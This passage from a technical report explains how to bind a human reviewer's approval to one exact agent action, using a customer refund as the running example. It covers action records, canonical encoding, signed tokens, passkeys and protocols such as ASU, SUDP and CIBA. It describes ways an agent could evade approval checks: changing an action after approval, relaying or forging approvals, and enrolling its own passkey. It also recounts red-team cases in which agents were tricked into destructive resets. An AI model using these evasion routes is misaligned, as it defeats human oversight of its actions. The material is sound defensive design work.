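Weng focuses on that case in coding agents, which run commands whose effects may be hidden in encoded text or in another file. His Consent Integrity property requires a trusted program outside the agent, the mediator, to describe the real command to the reviewer. The approval must travel over a channel that the agent cannot imitate or answer, and it must be valid only for that command. The mediator decodes disguised text, reads the scripts that a command would run, and reports facts such as network destinations, access to passwords and irreversible deletions. It labels any command it cannot classify "uninspectable" and asks the reviewer.

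Weng built the analysis and the link between approval and command, but assumed the other two requirements: that the agent cannot bypass the mediator and that the approval channel is secure. His tests show how hard the analysis is even with those assumptions. Of 1,330 known ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, 10.0% passed without a prompt, all through programs on the mediator's list of trusted tools. The mediator also marked 87.0% of 28,798 everyday commands as uninspectable. A longer list of trusted tools would reduce the prompts but let more misuse through, and Weng concludes that a mediator that sees only the commands cannot avoid this trade-off. Reviewers also have little reason to stop at a label that appears on almost nine out of ten ordinary commands.

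The refund largely avoids the problem because it is a fixed operation with a few known fields. That is a good reason to give agents narrow tools, such as "refund this payment", instead of general access to a command line. ASU goes further and rejects any request with a field that the tool's description doesn't list.

Even a narrow operation can leave some details unknown. If the payment system is down and trusted code cannot identify the card, the approval step should *fail closed*, meaning it refuses the action because it cannot complete a check. Asking the reviewer to approve a refund to an unknown payee would only pass the problem to them. If a warehouse entry is missing, however, the reviewer can telephone the warehouse. Hossain and colleagues recommend sending such cases to a person and stating which evidence is missing. In their tests, a monitor that blocked everything it couldn't decide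 on let only 76.7% of harmless tasks finish when its logs were incomplete.

### What a truthful screen leaves to the reviewer

A reviewer may not know what to do even when every row of the refund screen is true. For example, the payee row may show that the money is going to a different card from the one behind P-77. The customer may have closed the old account, or a thief may have taken over the customer's email. A reviewer who doesn't know how the company verifies replacement cards can't tell from the screen which of these happened. Weng accordingly claims only that the display is faithful, and leaves open whether people understand it.

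Volunteers answered 57.1% of comprehension questions correctly with the short description and 81.7% with the best screen, so even with the best screen they got nearly one in five wrong. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the best screen and 7 of 30 with the full log, although both contained the necessary facts.

An audit also cannot establish that anyone read the screen. According to the FIDO Alliance, an auditor of a confirmed payment can verify that the right person controlled the key and was able to see the text. A reviewer who compared the two cards leaves the same evidence as one who clicked after a second. A heavy workload can make such quick approvals normal. Someone with 200 refunds to review in an hour has 18 seconds for each, less than half the time the volunteers typically spent on the full log.

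## Writing down exactly what is approved: case, operation, amount and payee

A reviewer who approves the refund on C-1042 agrees to one payment, so the action record has to describe only that payment. If the record omits a field, that field's value can change after approval without changing the digest.

### The refund, field by field

The record for the refund could contain these twelve fields:

| Field | Value | What could happen if the record left it out |
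|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Northfield Shop | The refund could go through at another company with a case of the same number |
| Case | C-1042 | The approval could pay a refund on C-1043 |
| Operation | Refund to card | The system could charge the customer EUR 184.00 instead of refunding it |
| Original payment | P-77 | The refund could count against another payment, leaving P-77 open to a second refund |
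| Amount | 18400 cents | The company could pay EUR 1,840.00 |
| Currency | EUR | The company could pay 184 pounds |
| Payee | Full identifier of the card behind P-77 | The money could go to a stranger's card |
| Resource version | 7 | The company could repeat a refund that a colleague has already made |
| Requester | Agent "service-desk-2" | Another agent could use the approval |
| Policy version | Refund rules, version 12 | An approval given under old rules could pass as one given under new rules |
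| Expiry | Ten minutes after the decision | Someone could use the approval next month |
| Unique number | 90017 | One approval could serve two identical requests |

A *tenant* is one of several organisations that share the same software but keep their data separate. Two tenants can both have a case C-1042, so both the tenant and the case number are needed to identify a case.

The requester field also lets the system stop people from approving their own requests. The policy version matters when the rules change before a request is executed. If the company lowers this reviewer's limit from EUR 500 to EUR 150 five minutes after the approval, the execution service needs the recorded version to detect that the approval was given under the old rules. Some companies would still honour it, and others would ask for a new approval.

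The unique number is needed because the payment system might take a few minutes to report the first refund to the case system. Until it does, C-1042 stays at version 7, and without the number a second request for EUR 184.00 would have the same fields as the first, and therefore the same digest. Once the refund is reported, the case moves to version 8 and a repeated request would fail.

The ten minutes before expiry start with the decision, which comes after trusted code has fixed the record. The record can therefore contain only the length of the period, and the approval has to contain the actual expiry time. In UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, the lecture slides with the make-up quiz, the object to approve contains the operation, its targets and its preconditions. The approval contains the digest of that object, the approver's identity, the times of issue and expiry, and a *nonce*,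 a number that the system accepts only once. Putting the nonce in the approval prevents someone from using that approval twice. Putting it in the record also distinguishes two otherwise identical requests, and a system can do both.

### What belongs in the record and what does not

The record should contain final values, such as the card's identifier. If it contains only "customer's default card", the customer, or a thief with the customer's password, can switch the default to another card after the approval without changing the digest.

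Some actions involve more text than a record can comfortably hold, which is why the quiz record contains only a digest of the questions. A record for an email could likewise contain only a digest of the message body and attachments, as long as the approval screen shows the reviewer the text itself.

Kodathala and colleagues build their record from the tool the agent requests, the values it supplies and the context of the request, such as the person, session and agent involved. They leave out the agent's free-text explanation. If they included it, two identical refunds with differently worded reasons would have different digests, and the reviewer's approval would appear to cover claims that nobody had checked. A company may still want to log the explanation separately, because an investigator will want to know what the reviewer read.

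### Amount and payee in European payment law

European banks already use a much shorter version of such a record. When a customer pays online, the bank often has to apply *strong customer authentication*, which combines independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone, and produces an authentication code. Under Article 5 of the EU's technical standards, headed *Dynamic linking*, the bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. The bank must also check that the code matches the amount and payee the payer agreed to. Any change to either makes the code invalid.

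If malware changes a payment from EUR 184.00 to EUR 1,840.00 after the customer has confirmed it, the code no longer matches the payment and the bank needs a new one. The recitals of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017), which contains Article 5, explain that remote payments carry a higher risk of fraud. They allow banks to use one-time passwords, digital signatures or other cryptographic methods that meet the requirements.

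Article 5 applies to payment providers that authenticate a payer. It does not cover an employee who approves a refund inside a company, but it is a useful model. Kodathala and colleagues extend it from the amount and payee to the whole action. Amount and payee do not always identify a single action. If the customer on C-1042 had another open case, also for EUR 184.00 and paid with the same card, an approval tied only to amount and payee would fit both cases. Other actions, such as changing a customer's address, have no amount.

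### How much of the payee's identifier to cover

Some bank customers generate their codes on small devices that accept only digits, but an IBAN, the international format for bank account numbers, also contains letters. Someone therefore asked the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafted the standards, whether a code could cover only part of the payee's IBAN. According to the EBA's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, a meaningful part of the IBAN is enough, "or none at all", provided the process still meets the requirements of Article 5.

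A code can be specific to a payee without containing any information about the payee. For example, a bank could store the payee on its own server beside a random code, and cancel the code if the payee changes. The EBA gives no example, so this is only one way to read its answer. This method does show that a digest is one of several ways to bind an approval, and that the others depend on keeping the stored record safe.

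A refund system has no reason to shorten the identifier, because software computes the digest and nobody types it into a device. Shortening is also risky. If the record contains only the last four digits of a card, about one card in 10,000 will match, so a criminal with 10,000 stolen card numbers could expect to find one that fits the approval.

Many companies store a substitute reference from their payment provider instead of the full card number. The record can use this reference too, as long as it always refers to the same card. If the provider moves the reference to a new card when the old one expires, the payee can change without changing the digest.

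### What the new EU payment rules change

The EU is about to replace PSD2, the directive behind these standards, with a Payment Services Regulation and a third directive. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028*, the European Parliament's economic affairs committee has approved the package, and the full Parliament is provisionally due to vote on 14 December 2026. Most of the rules would apply from late 2028 or 2029.

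The reform does not appear to change the link between the code, the amount and the payee. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) lists no such change in its summary of the main measures. Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* describes the rules on strong customer authentication as refined, with clearer provisions on when they apply and on merchant-initiated payments.

The legal status of the details may change more than their content. Interviewed by Ifrim (2026) in *The strategic impact of PSD3 and PSR*, the lawyer Scott McInnes explains that the package puts into legislation several requirements that previously appeared only in technical standards or non-binding guidance. He mentions the EBA's published answers as one source of that guidance, but doesn't mention the answer about the payee. Breaches could also become expensive, because the compromise text from the Council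 of the EU (2026) requires countries to set the maximum fine for companies that breach the fraud-prevention rules, including those on strong customer authentication, at 10% of annual turnover or more.

For a record like the one for C-1042, binding ensures that the money goes to the approved account, but it cannot show that the account belongs to the person named on the screen. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer to check the payee's name against the account number for euro transfers, and the new regulation extends this check to all credit transfers. According to William Fry's *PSR PSD3 EU payment services legislation is agreed*, the political agreement requires the provider to refuse the payment if the two do not match. A company that refunds customers by bank transfer should therefore run the name check before it finalizes the record, so that the reviewer sees the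 result.

### Amounts that need no further arithmetic

The amount in the approval record should be the number that the execution service sends to the payment system, because any calculation after the approval can change what the company pays.

The safest way to record an amount is as a whole number of the smallest currency unit, such as cents. Many programs store decimal fractions in a binary form that cannot represent most of them exactly. In JavaScript, multiplying 19.99 by 100 gives 1998.9999999999998, and a program that drops the fraction would pay EUR 19.98. *RFC 8785*, an internet document about writing data in a fixed form, likewise assumes that applications won't use this binary form for money.

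The currency determines what the whole number means. An amount of 18400 is EUR 184.00, 18,400 yen or 18.400 Kuwaiti dinars, because the euro has two decimal places, the yen has none and the dinar has three. A screen that always divides by 100 would show a refund of 18,400 yen as 184 yen. The trusted code needs a table of the number of decimal places for each currency, and it should reject any currency that isn't in the table.

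Rounding has to happen before the approval. If the company refunds P-77 in three equal parts, each part rounds to EUR 61.33 and the three add up to EUR 183.99, one cent less than the full refund. Someone has to decide which part includes that cent, and each record should then contain its own final amount.

Tax and fees create larger differences. At a tax rate of 19%, the EUR 184.00 on C-1042 consists of EUR 154.62 for the goods and EUR 29.38 in tax. If a program treats the approved EUR 184.00 as the price before tax, it will pay EUR 218.96. Deducting a return fee of EUR 4.00 after the approval would leave the customer with EUR 180.00. The record should contain the total that leaves the company's account. If the reviewer needs the breakdown, the record can include the parts, and trusted code can check that they add up.

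Sometimes nobody knows the final amount when the reviewer decides, for example because the refund includes postage that the customer has yet to pay. For payments whose final amount is unknown, the European Commission's payment rules require the authentication to be specific to the maximum the payer has agreed to. When a card payment blocks a sum in advance, as hotels often do, *Dynamic linking* ties the code to the blocked amount.

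An exact amount and a maximum need different field names, because the execution service has to treat them differently. For an exact amount it checks that the two numbers are equal, while for a maximum it accepts anything from one cent up to the limit. A maximum always leaves room for error or abuse. An approval for "up to EUR 500" on C-1042 would let the agent pay EUR 316 more than the customer is owed. Since the company knows that P-77 was for EUR 184.00, it has no reason to use a maximum here. (Article 5 also has a rule for batches of payments, which ties the code to the total and to the named payees.)

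### One way to write each record

Programs usually exchange records in JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. JSON allows many ways of writing the same content. These two lines describe the same refund, shortened here to three fields:

```
{"case": "C-1042", "amount": 18400, "currency": "EUR"}
{ "currency":"EUR", "amount":18400.0, "case":"C-1042" }
```

A digest is computed from the exact characters, so the two lines have different digests. If the approval system wrote the record one way and the execution service the other, the service would reject a valid refund. *Canonical encoding* prevents this by allowing only one way to write each record.

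Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define such an encoding for JSON. Software that follows it removes the spaces between elements, writes each number and string in a prescribed form, and sorts the fields by name, including fields inside other fields. It keeps lists in their original order, because the order may matter. Finally it converts the text into bytes with UTF-8, the usual encoding for text on the internet. Both lines above become:

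```
{"amount":18400,"case":"C-1042","currency":"EUR"}
```

Kodathala and colleagues then apply SHA-256, a widely used function that turns data of any length into a digest of 256 bits. For the full record of the refund:

```
h1 = SHA-256(canonical encoding of the record)
```

In theory two different records could share a digest, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair for SHA-256.

A digest doesn't keep its contents secret, however. Someone who knows every other field of the refund could try all 50,000 amounts up to EUR 500 and see which one produces h1. Using a long random value as the unique number, instead of the short 90017, would prevent this guessing as long as outsiders don't know the value.

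The encoding relies on several conditions that a refund system has to enforce itself:

- **No field may appear twice.** If a record contains one amount of 18400 and another of 184000, JavaScript's standard parser keeps the last one, while other software may keep the first. The screen could then show EUR 184.00 and the execution service pay EUR 1,840.00. RFC 8785 forbids duplicate names, but the check has to happen while the software reads the original text, before a parser discards one of the values.
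- **Large numbers need quotation marks.** JSON software can reliably handle whole numbers up to 9,007,199,254,740,991. In cents that is about EUR 90 trillion, far more than any refund. But the cryptocurrency ether has 18 decimal places, so the same limit is only about 0.009 ether. Rundgren and colleagues require such values to be written as strings.
- **Parsers must not tidy up strings.** In an example from the same document, one parser changes "055" to "55" and adds ".000" to the seconds in a time. A changed expiry time would give the record a new digest and block a valid refund.

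Text that looks identical can also produce different digests. A computer can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and RFC 8785 leaves both unchanged by design. The payee name "René" could therefore have two digests even though it looks the same on screen. This is a good reason to bind the approval to the card's identifier and treat the name as information for the reviewer.

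RFC 8785 is an informational document, not an internet standard, although several open-source programs implement it. A company can also avoid canonical encoding by saving the exact bytes of the record and passing them along unchanged. Rundgren and colleagues point out that JSON Web Signature, a format for signed data, does this by wrapping the data in a fixed encoding. However, people can't then read the record directly in logs. Either method works if every part of the system uses it.

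### Why joining the fields together fails

A programmer might skip JSON and simply join the values into one piece of text before computing the digest. With only the case and the amount in cents, this can happen:

| Case | Amount in cents | Joined text | Digest of the structured record |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-1042 | 18400 | C-104218400 | h1 |
| C-10421 | 8400 | C-104218400 | h2 |

Both refunds produce the same joined text and therefore the same digest, so an approval for one is valid for the other. The structured records have different digests because the field names and punctuation mark where the case number ends and the amount begins.

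This collision could let a refund above the company's EUR 100 threshold skip human review. A refund of EUR 84.00 is below the threshold, so no reviewer would see it. If the system recorded automatic approvals in the same way, the EUR 84.00 refund on C-10421 would create a valid approval for EUR 184.00 on C-1042.

Adding a separator helps in this case, since "C-1042|18400" and "C-10421|8400" are different. But it fails if a field can contain the separator. The payee "Smith|A" with the reference "B" gives the same text as the payee "Smith" with the reference "A|B". JSON avoids this by enclosing strings in quotation marks and putting a backslash before any quotation mark inside them.

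The record should also state what kind of record it is. Otherwise a refund and a new charge could have the same field names and values, and so the same digest. The operation field prevents this, and a format version number prevents a similar mix-up when the company later changes what a field means.

### Refusing fields the system does not know

Software often ignores fields it doesn't recognise so that older programs can still read newer data. This is dangerous in an approval step because an unknown field can contain a second payee, which the approval software would leave out of both the screen and the digest. If the execution service then passes the agent's original request to a payment system that supports the field, the company pays someone the reviewer never saw.

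Including the unknown field in the digest would stop the agent from changing it after the approval, but the reviewer would still not know what the field does. Refusing the request, as ASU does, is safer.

The system should refuse a request if its record is missing a field, instead of filling the gap with a default. If the record has no currency, for example, one program may assume euros and another may use the currency of the customer's account.

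Rejecting every record that doesn't fit the format makes the format harder to change. When the company adds a field for return fees, for example, every program that has not been updated will reject the new records. The company can manage this by giving the new format its own version number, so that programs can support both versions for a while and still reject anything that fits neither.

### Expressing the record in OAuth

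A company can write such a record in its own format or use a standard built on OAuth, a framework that lets people give an application limited access to an account without sharing their password. OAuth's permissions, called *scopes*, are usually broad, such as permission to read a profile. *RFC 9396*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, adds Rich Authorization Requests, which can describe a single payment. Each request contains one or more JSON objects, and each object's type determines which fields it may have.

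Their main example is a payment of EUR 123.50. The table compares it with a possible version for the refund:

| Part | Payment in RFC 9396 | Refund on C-1042 |
|---|---|---|
| Type | payment_initiation | card_refund_v1, defined by the company |
| Permitted actions | Start the payment, check its status, cancel it | Make the refund |
| Amount | "123.50", EUR | 18400 cents, EUR |
| Payee | Merchant A and an IBAN | Identifier of the card behind P-77 |
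| Reference | Merchant's reference number | C-1042, version 7, and payment P-77 |

The application sends this object to an *authorization server*, which requests the user's consent and issues an access token linked to the approved details. The service that makes the payment then gets those details from the token or by querying the authorization server. For the refund, the agent would be the application and the execution service would make the payment.

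RFC 9396 requires the authorization server to refuse authorization details with an unknown type, an unknown or missing field, or a value of the wrong kind. But it doesn't specify which fields a refund needs. The payment object in the example has no case version, expiry or unique number, so the company would have to define these itself or put them elsewhere in the token.

An object with several values in each field can grant more than it seems to. In one of the RFC's examples, an application requests read and write access to contacts and photos. If the user agrees, the application can read and write both. A refund object listing cases C-1042 and C-1043 with amounts of EUR 184.00 and EUR 120.00 could likewise allow a refund of EUR 184.00 on either case. Using a separate object for each refund avoids this.

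The details can also change during the consent process. The authorization server may add information, such as the account the user chooses to pay from, so the system should compute the digest only after the record is complete. If a reviewer could lower the amount on the approval screen, doing so would create a new record with a new digest.

Lodderstedt and colleagues provide no general method for comparing two requests, because the meaning of the fields depends on the service. Permission to write may include permission to read, for instance, so two requests can differ even though one covers the other. A one-off refund is simpler because the execution service can require the records to be identical and ask for approval again if anything differs.

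Even the RFC's examples would fail such a comparison. The payee is "Merchant A" when the details are inside the token and "Merchant123" when the payment service requests them, although the IBAN is the same. A person would probably overlook the difference, but a digest that included the name would not match.

An unfinished proposal, *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), would make it easier for different systems to agree on the fields by having authorization servers publish machine-readable definitions of each type. A service that receives insufficient details could also reply with an object that the application can use in a new request. If the refund service replied that the case version was missing, the agent could submit a complete request, but the reviewer would have to approve it again because the new record would have a different digest.

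## Issuing an approval token that the agent cannot produce

The agent can also compute the digest of the refund on C-1042, so the execution service needs proof that a reviewer approved that digest, and the agent must not be able to forge that proof.

Kodathala and colleagues set two conditions for such a proof. An attacker who takes over the agent must still be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that executes. The first condition comes from two-factor login. A password and a one-time code normally force a thief to steal two things, but they count as only one factor if the victim types both into the same phishing page. Where the proof is kept therefore matters more than its type. A passkey stored on the agent's own machine adds no protection, and neither does a code generator whose secret the agent can read.

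The attacker in this analysis controls everything the agent can reach: its memory, its tools, the machine it runs on, any passwords stored there, and every channel it can read or write.

### Four approvals against the two conditions

| Approval | Can the agent obtain it without a genuine decision? | What the approval names |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" in the agent's chat | Yes, if it can post in the chat or someone else answers | Nothing |
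| One-time code typed into the chat | It cannot invent the code, but it can read it and use it elsewhere | Nothing |
| Approval of the session on the reviewer's phone | No | The session |
| Approval of digest h1 on the reviewer's phone | No | The refund of EUR 184.00 on C-1042 |

A "yes" in the chat is the weakest form of approval because the agent writes the question and anyone with access to the chat can answer it. Kodathala and colleagues cite two cases from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week red-team study. In one, after an outsider changed their display name to the owner's and opened a private channel, the agent deleted its own memory files and reassigned administrative access. In the other, two agents rightly distrusted an email but checked it by asking the owner's chat account, which might itself have been compromised.

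A one-time code requires the reviewer's phone, but once the reviewer types it into the chat, it can authorize any request. In the AgentDojo replays with a lying agent, the code stopped no more attacks than an approval screen the agent had written.

If a reviewer approves a whole session on a separate phone, the agent cannot produce that approval itself, but the approval is not bound to a specific action. In scripted tests by Kodathala and colleagues, an agent that changed the action after approval succeeded in every trial against session approvals and one-time codes, but never against approvals bound to a digest of the action. An agent could still produce a digest-bound approval if it could reach the signing key or the page where the reviewer decides.

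### A database record, a signed token or a passkey signature

The simplest way to carry the reviewer's decision to the execution service is to store it in a record on the approval service's server. The record contains the action, its digest h1, the reviewer's name, the expiry time and the status "approved". The agent gets only an *opaque identifier*, a long random string that points to the record. The execution service looks up the record and pays the refund specified there. Someone who steals the identifier can trigger only the refund that the reviewer approved, and the company can cancel the approval by changing the record.

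This design depends entirely on the server. Anyone who can write to its database can create an approval, and an auditor has to trust the company's copy. *OASNT* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, describes the usual approval as a row in a table or a flag on a session, and points out that an investigator can't tell from that record what the approver read.

The approval record can also be missing. *ADR-132* (2026), a design document from the web-publishing project TYPO3, describes a function for recording approvals that caught every error, logged a warning and let the run continue, so a destructive action could go ahead with no record of who had approved it. An approval service should not continue until it has stored the decision.

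An execution service on a separate network, or at another company, may be unable to look up the record. The approval service can then issue a signed token, which ASU offers as an option. If the reviewer approves the refund at 14:02, the token could contain:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | h1 | Ties the token to this refund |
| Audience | refund-service | Names the only service that may accept it |
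| Expiry | 14:12 | Ends the approval after ten minutes |
| Unique number | A long random value | Lets the service recognise a token it has already used |

The approval service signs these fields with a private key that never leaves it. The execution service has only the public key, so it can check tokens but can't make them. The agent can carry and read the token but can't alter it. The audience matters if the company also runs a backup refund service and each service keeps its own list of used numbers. Both services could then accept the same token if it had no audience, and pay the customer twice.

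Some systems use one shared secret key to make tokens and to check them. This is fast, but the execution service could forge approvals, and an outsider couldn't tell which service had created a disputed one. Separate keys for signing and checking solve that problem, although the signature still proves only that the approval service issued the token. An administrator with access to that service's private key could sign tokens for refunds that no reviewer saw.

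A passkey signature removes this power from the administrator. The private key stays on the reviewer's device, and the approval service holds only the public key. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), another individual draft, makes it a design goal that the operator runs the approval process but cannot forge the approver's signature. Anyone with the public key can later check the signature without access to the company's systems, though they also need good evidence of whose key it was. According to the draft, a receipt checked offline can't prove that two separate services didn't both act on it.

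| Design | Who controls the secret | What an outsider can verify later |
|---|---|---|
| Server record | There is no signing key; the operator controls the database | Nothing, without trusting the operator |
| Signed token | Approval service | The service issued a token for h1 |
| Passkey signature | Reviewer's device | The reviewer's device signed an approval of h1 |

A company can combine these designs. ASU normally executes from a server record and stores the reviewer's passkey signature with it as evidence.

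### The refund in ASU, up to the signature

ASU's central component is a gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent and holds the credentials for carrying out actions. For the refund on C-1042 it would work like this:

1. The agent, which holds only a session token, sends the gateway its refund request and, if it likes, an explanation.
2. The gateway builds the action record, computes h1 and applies the company's rules. The refund is above EUR 100, so it needs approval.
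3. The gateway stores the record as pending and returns an opaque identifier. The agent receives no code, no screen text and no challenge.
4. The reviewer opens the approval page on a phone. The page comes directly from the gateway and shows the screen built from the record.
5. When the reviewer approves, the page passes a challenge to the phone's passkey. The reviewer unlocks the passkey, for example with a fingerprint, and the device signs.
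6. The gateway checks the signature against the reviewer's public key. It also checks that the signature came from the right website and that the phone verified its user. Then it saves the signature as a receipt and marks the request as approved.

A passkey challenge is normally a random value that shows the signature is new. ASU computes it from the approval instead:

```
c = SHA-256(canonical encoding of
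    {tag: "ASU-APPROVAL-v2", digest: h1,
     approval_id: id, nonce: n, grant_digest: null})
```

The tag keeps a signature made for another purpose, such as logging in, from counting as an approval. The identifier and the nonce distinguish this request from any other with the same digest. The last field is empty because the reviewer is approving only this refund. If the reviewer also ticked "allow similar", that field would contain the digest of the wider permission.

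The gateway verified a passkey approval in a median of 3.4 milliseconds on a laptop, so nearly all of the approval delay comes from the reviewer reading and deciding.

### The phone signs a challenge it does not display

The phone doesn't display what it signs, so the reviewer sees the amount and payee only on the web page, which also sets the challenge.

The approval page could therefore show the refund of EUR 184.00 on C-1042 while passing the phone the challenge for a refund of EUR 480.00 on C-1043. The reviewer's signature would be valid, the gateway would pay the EUR 480.00, and an auditor would conclude that the reviewer had approved it. ASU refuses the agent's session token everywhere in the approval process, so the agent can't set this up. But someone who controls the gateway's website could, and Kodathala and colleagues mark their design as only partly protected against it. They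 claim that the receipt proves which digest the device signed, but that it proves what the reviewer saw only if the page displayed the action correctly.

OASNT tries to strengthen the evidence by having the phone sign two digests, one of the action and one of the text as displayed. The signed object also includes the phone's own assessment of whether its software is intact. An investigator could then compare the text with the action, but would still depend on the phone's software to have reported both correctly.

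### How ADR 0030, SUDP and CIBA compare

Microsoft (2026) includes approval workflows in its Agent Governance Toolkit to protect against agents that exploit people's trust. ADR 0030, an architecture decision record that the project accepted in June 2026, describes the design for approvals. Like ASU, the design ties each approval to a digest of the whole action, lets the approval work only once, and fails closed. It also keeps a log in which each entry depends on the previous one, so later changes are detectable. Under ADR 0030, a language model's output can never count as a human approval.

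Kodathala and colleagues call it the strongest outside design they tested. When they changed an action after approval, the software refused it because the digest no longer matched. However, the reviewer does not sign the approval, so an outsider has to trust the operator. Under ADR 0030, each company is also responsible for keeping the approval away from the agent's machine. The researchers found that three of five sample decimal numbers would produce a different digest in software written in another programming language. This mismatch could block a valid refund but could not let a false one through, and storing EUR 184.00 as 18400 cents avoids it.

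Another danger is that many agents hold the passwords and access keys for the services they use, and a planted instruction can make them misuse or reveal those secrets. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 17,022 agent skills that found exploitable credential leaks in 520. Its protocol gives the secrets to a *custodian*, a service that the agent cannot control.

For the refund, the secret would be the company's access key at its payment provider. The agent proposes the refund, and the custodian sends the proposal and a single-use random value to the reviewer's device. The device displays the proposal, and if the reviewer taps to approve it, the device signs that value together with the proposal's digest. With the same tap, the passkey derives a second key, which the device sends to the custodian through an encrypted channel. The custodian needs this key to decrypt the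 access key. It then makes the refund and returns only the result to the agent.

In ASU, by contrast, the gateway can always use its payment credentials. SUDP's custodian can't use the credentials from its stored data alone, so someone who copies its database gets only encrypted secrets. An attacker who reads the custodian's memory during a refund can still steal the credentials, unless the custodian runs in protected hardware. SUDP also makes a lost phone more serious. If the company has enrolled only one passkey and the reviewer deletes it, the custodian can no longer decrypt the access key, so the company should enrol a spare.

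Yu and colleagues support SUDP with proofs on paper and leave machine-checked proofs to future work. Their proofs assume, as ASU's do, that trusted software shows the reviewer the complete action. SUDP also allows an agent with its own authority to be the approver, so a company that requires human approval has to enforce that when it decides whose keys to accept.

CIBA is older than both and comes from identity services. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines a way for an application to request someone's consent on a separate device. The application contacts an identity provider, which immediately returns an identifier and then asks the user for consent on their phone. After the user consents, the provider issues tokens to the application. One of the paper's examples is a bank teller who needs to authenticate a customer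 at the counter.

CIBA keeps the decision out of the agent's chat, but it doesn't by itself bind the decision to a refund. Neither does the optional `binding_message` in the request, a short text written by the application, such as a code, that the user can compare on two screens. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity scheme, requires the message in one use case as a readable statement of purpose, but the text still comes from the party requesting consent.

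A company can name the exact refund by combining CIBA with the payment objects from RFC 9396. Even then, as Kodathala and colleagues point out, the user doesn't sign the details, and the application receives a bearer token. If the agent is that application, it can try to use the token on its own. The company should therefore make the approval service the CIBA application and give the agent only an opaque identifier.

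### What the formal analysis of ASU proves

Testing can show that particular attacks fail, but it can't cover every order in which an attacker might send messages. Kodathala and colleagues therefore modelled ASU in Tamarin, where the agent chooses every action and every explanation, sees everything the gateway returns to it and every signature, and can send the gateway any message. The proofs cover any number of sessions. They rest on three assumptions:

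- The reviewer decides from the trusted fields on the screen and ignores the agent's explanation.
- Only the person who holds the device can enrol the first passkey for an account.
- The page shows the action that belongs to the challenge it asks the device to sign.

With all three assumptions in place, Tamarin confirmed that an action executes only if the reviewer approved that action. The researchers dropped one assumption at a time, and each time Tamarin found an attack. Without closed enrolment, for example, the agent can register its own passkey for a reviewer who doesn't have one yet and approve its own requests.

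An approval works at most once even if all three assumptions are false. If enrolment was closed, a valid receipt proves that the reviewer's device signed the digest, even if the page showed false information or the reviewer believed the agent's explanation.

The same analysis identifies what each weaker design gives up:

| Design | Guarantee it loses |
|---|---|
| Approval of the whole session | The action that executes is the one the reviewer approved, and the one the device signed |
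| Screen written by the agent | The action that executes is the one the reviewer approved; the agent cannot get an approval for something else |
| One-time code or "yes" relayed through the chat | The same two guarantees as with the agent's own screen |
| ASU without marking approvals as used | One approval allows only one execution |
| ASU with a shared secret key instead of a passkey | An outsider can tell who made the approval |

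A shared secret key is adequate if nobody outside the company will ever need to verify an approval.

All 53 statements that the researchers checked gave the expected result, including those they expected to fail. But the proofs apply to a simplified model, not to the gateway's roughly 5,600 lines of Python. The model also leaves out expiry times, so the proofs don't show that the refund's ten-minute limit works.

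### Is a second device worth it?

ASU asks the reviewer to approve on a phone. Kodathala and colleagues also tested a version in which trusted software shows the same screen on the machine where the agent runs, without a second device or a signature. It gave the same result as ASU in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and simulated reviewer, and in every AgentDojo test. The other three combinations involved standing approvals, which the same-machine version didn't offer, so the phone made no measurable difference.

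This result provides little evidence about attacks on the machine itself, because the researchers compromised the agent but never the machine's display. An attacker who controls the whole machine could change what the screen shows or press the button, but would not be able to reach a decision made on a phone. The phone also provides the signature that an outsider can check. Kodathala and colleagues conclude that a second device is worthwhile when the agent's machine may be compromised or when the company may have to prove an approval to someone else.

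Whether the reviewer needs a separate phone to sign approvals depends on where the agent runs. A coding agent often runs on its user's laptop, where it may be able to reach the approval window. The refund agent would more likely run on a company server while the reviewer works at a separate computer. In that case, a passkey built into the reviewer's computer could supply the signature without a phone. A separate phone would still help if the agent could control the reviewer's browser.

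### Who may approve

A signature identifies a key, and the company decides during enrolment whose key it is. If a new reviewer has an account but no passkey, and whoever opens the enrolment page first can register one, the agent can register its own. ASU requires a one-time token for enrolment, delivered by a separate route. At a service desk, that route shouldn't be ordinary email, because the agent reads email. A manager could hand over the token in person.

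Changes to the list of keys also need protection. In SUDP, adding or removing a passkey requires authorization with an existing passkey. When a reviewer leaves, the company should stop accepting their key immediately but keep the public key and the dates when it was valid, because auditors need them to check that reviewer's past approvals.

A valid signature also doesn't show that the reviewer had the authority to approve. The reviewer on C-1042 could sign a refund of EUR 1,840.00, but the approval service has to reject it because the reviewer's limit is EUR 500. For larger or riskier actions, the company can require more than one person. A code sample from Microsoft sets a minimum of two approvals and a timeout of 30 minutes. The system should count approvals by person, because otherwise one reviewer with passkeys on a phone and a laptop could supply both approvals.

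Companies usually also forbid people to approve their own requests. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) includes this rule, and the rule would have stopped the red-team attack in which the same outsider requested and confirmed a destructive reset. The rule is harder to apply when an agent makes the request. The action record for C-1042 lists the agent "service-desk-2" as the requester, so comparing that name with the reviewer's would always pass. But if an employee told the agent to propose the refund and then approved it, that employee would have acted alone. The record therefore also needs a field for the person who instructed the agent. Trusted code should fill it in from the employee's login, since an agent could name somebody else.

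The rule doesn't suit every agent. Someone who asks a personal assistant to pay a bill is usually the right person to approve the payment. Their approval protects them against the agent, whereas a company also needs protection against its own staff.

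## Checking the approval at the moment of execution

At 14:03 the agent presents the token for the refund on C-1042, which the reviewer approved at 14:02. The execution service must verify that the approval is genuine, that it covers this refund, and that nothing relevant has changed since the reviewer gave it.

### Six checks, in order

| Check | What it means for this refund | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
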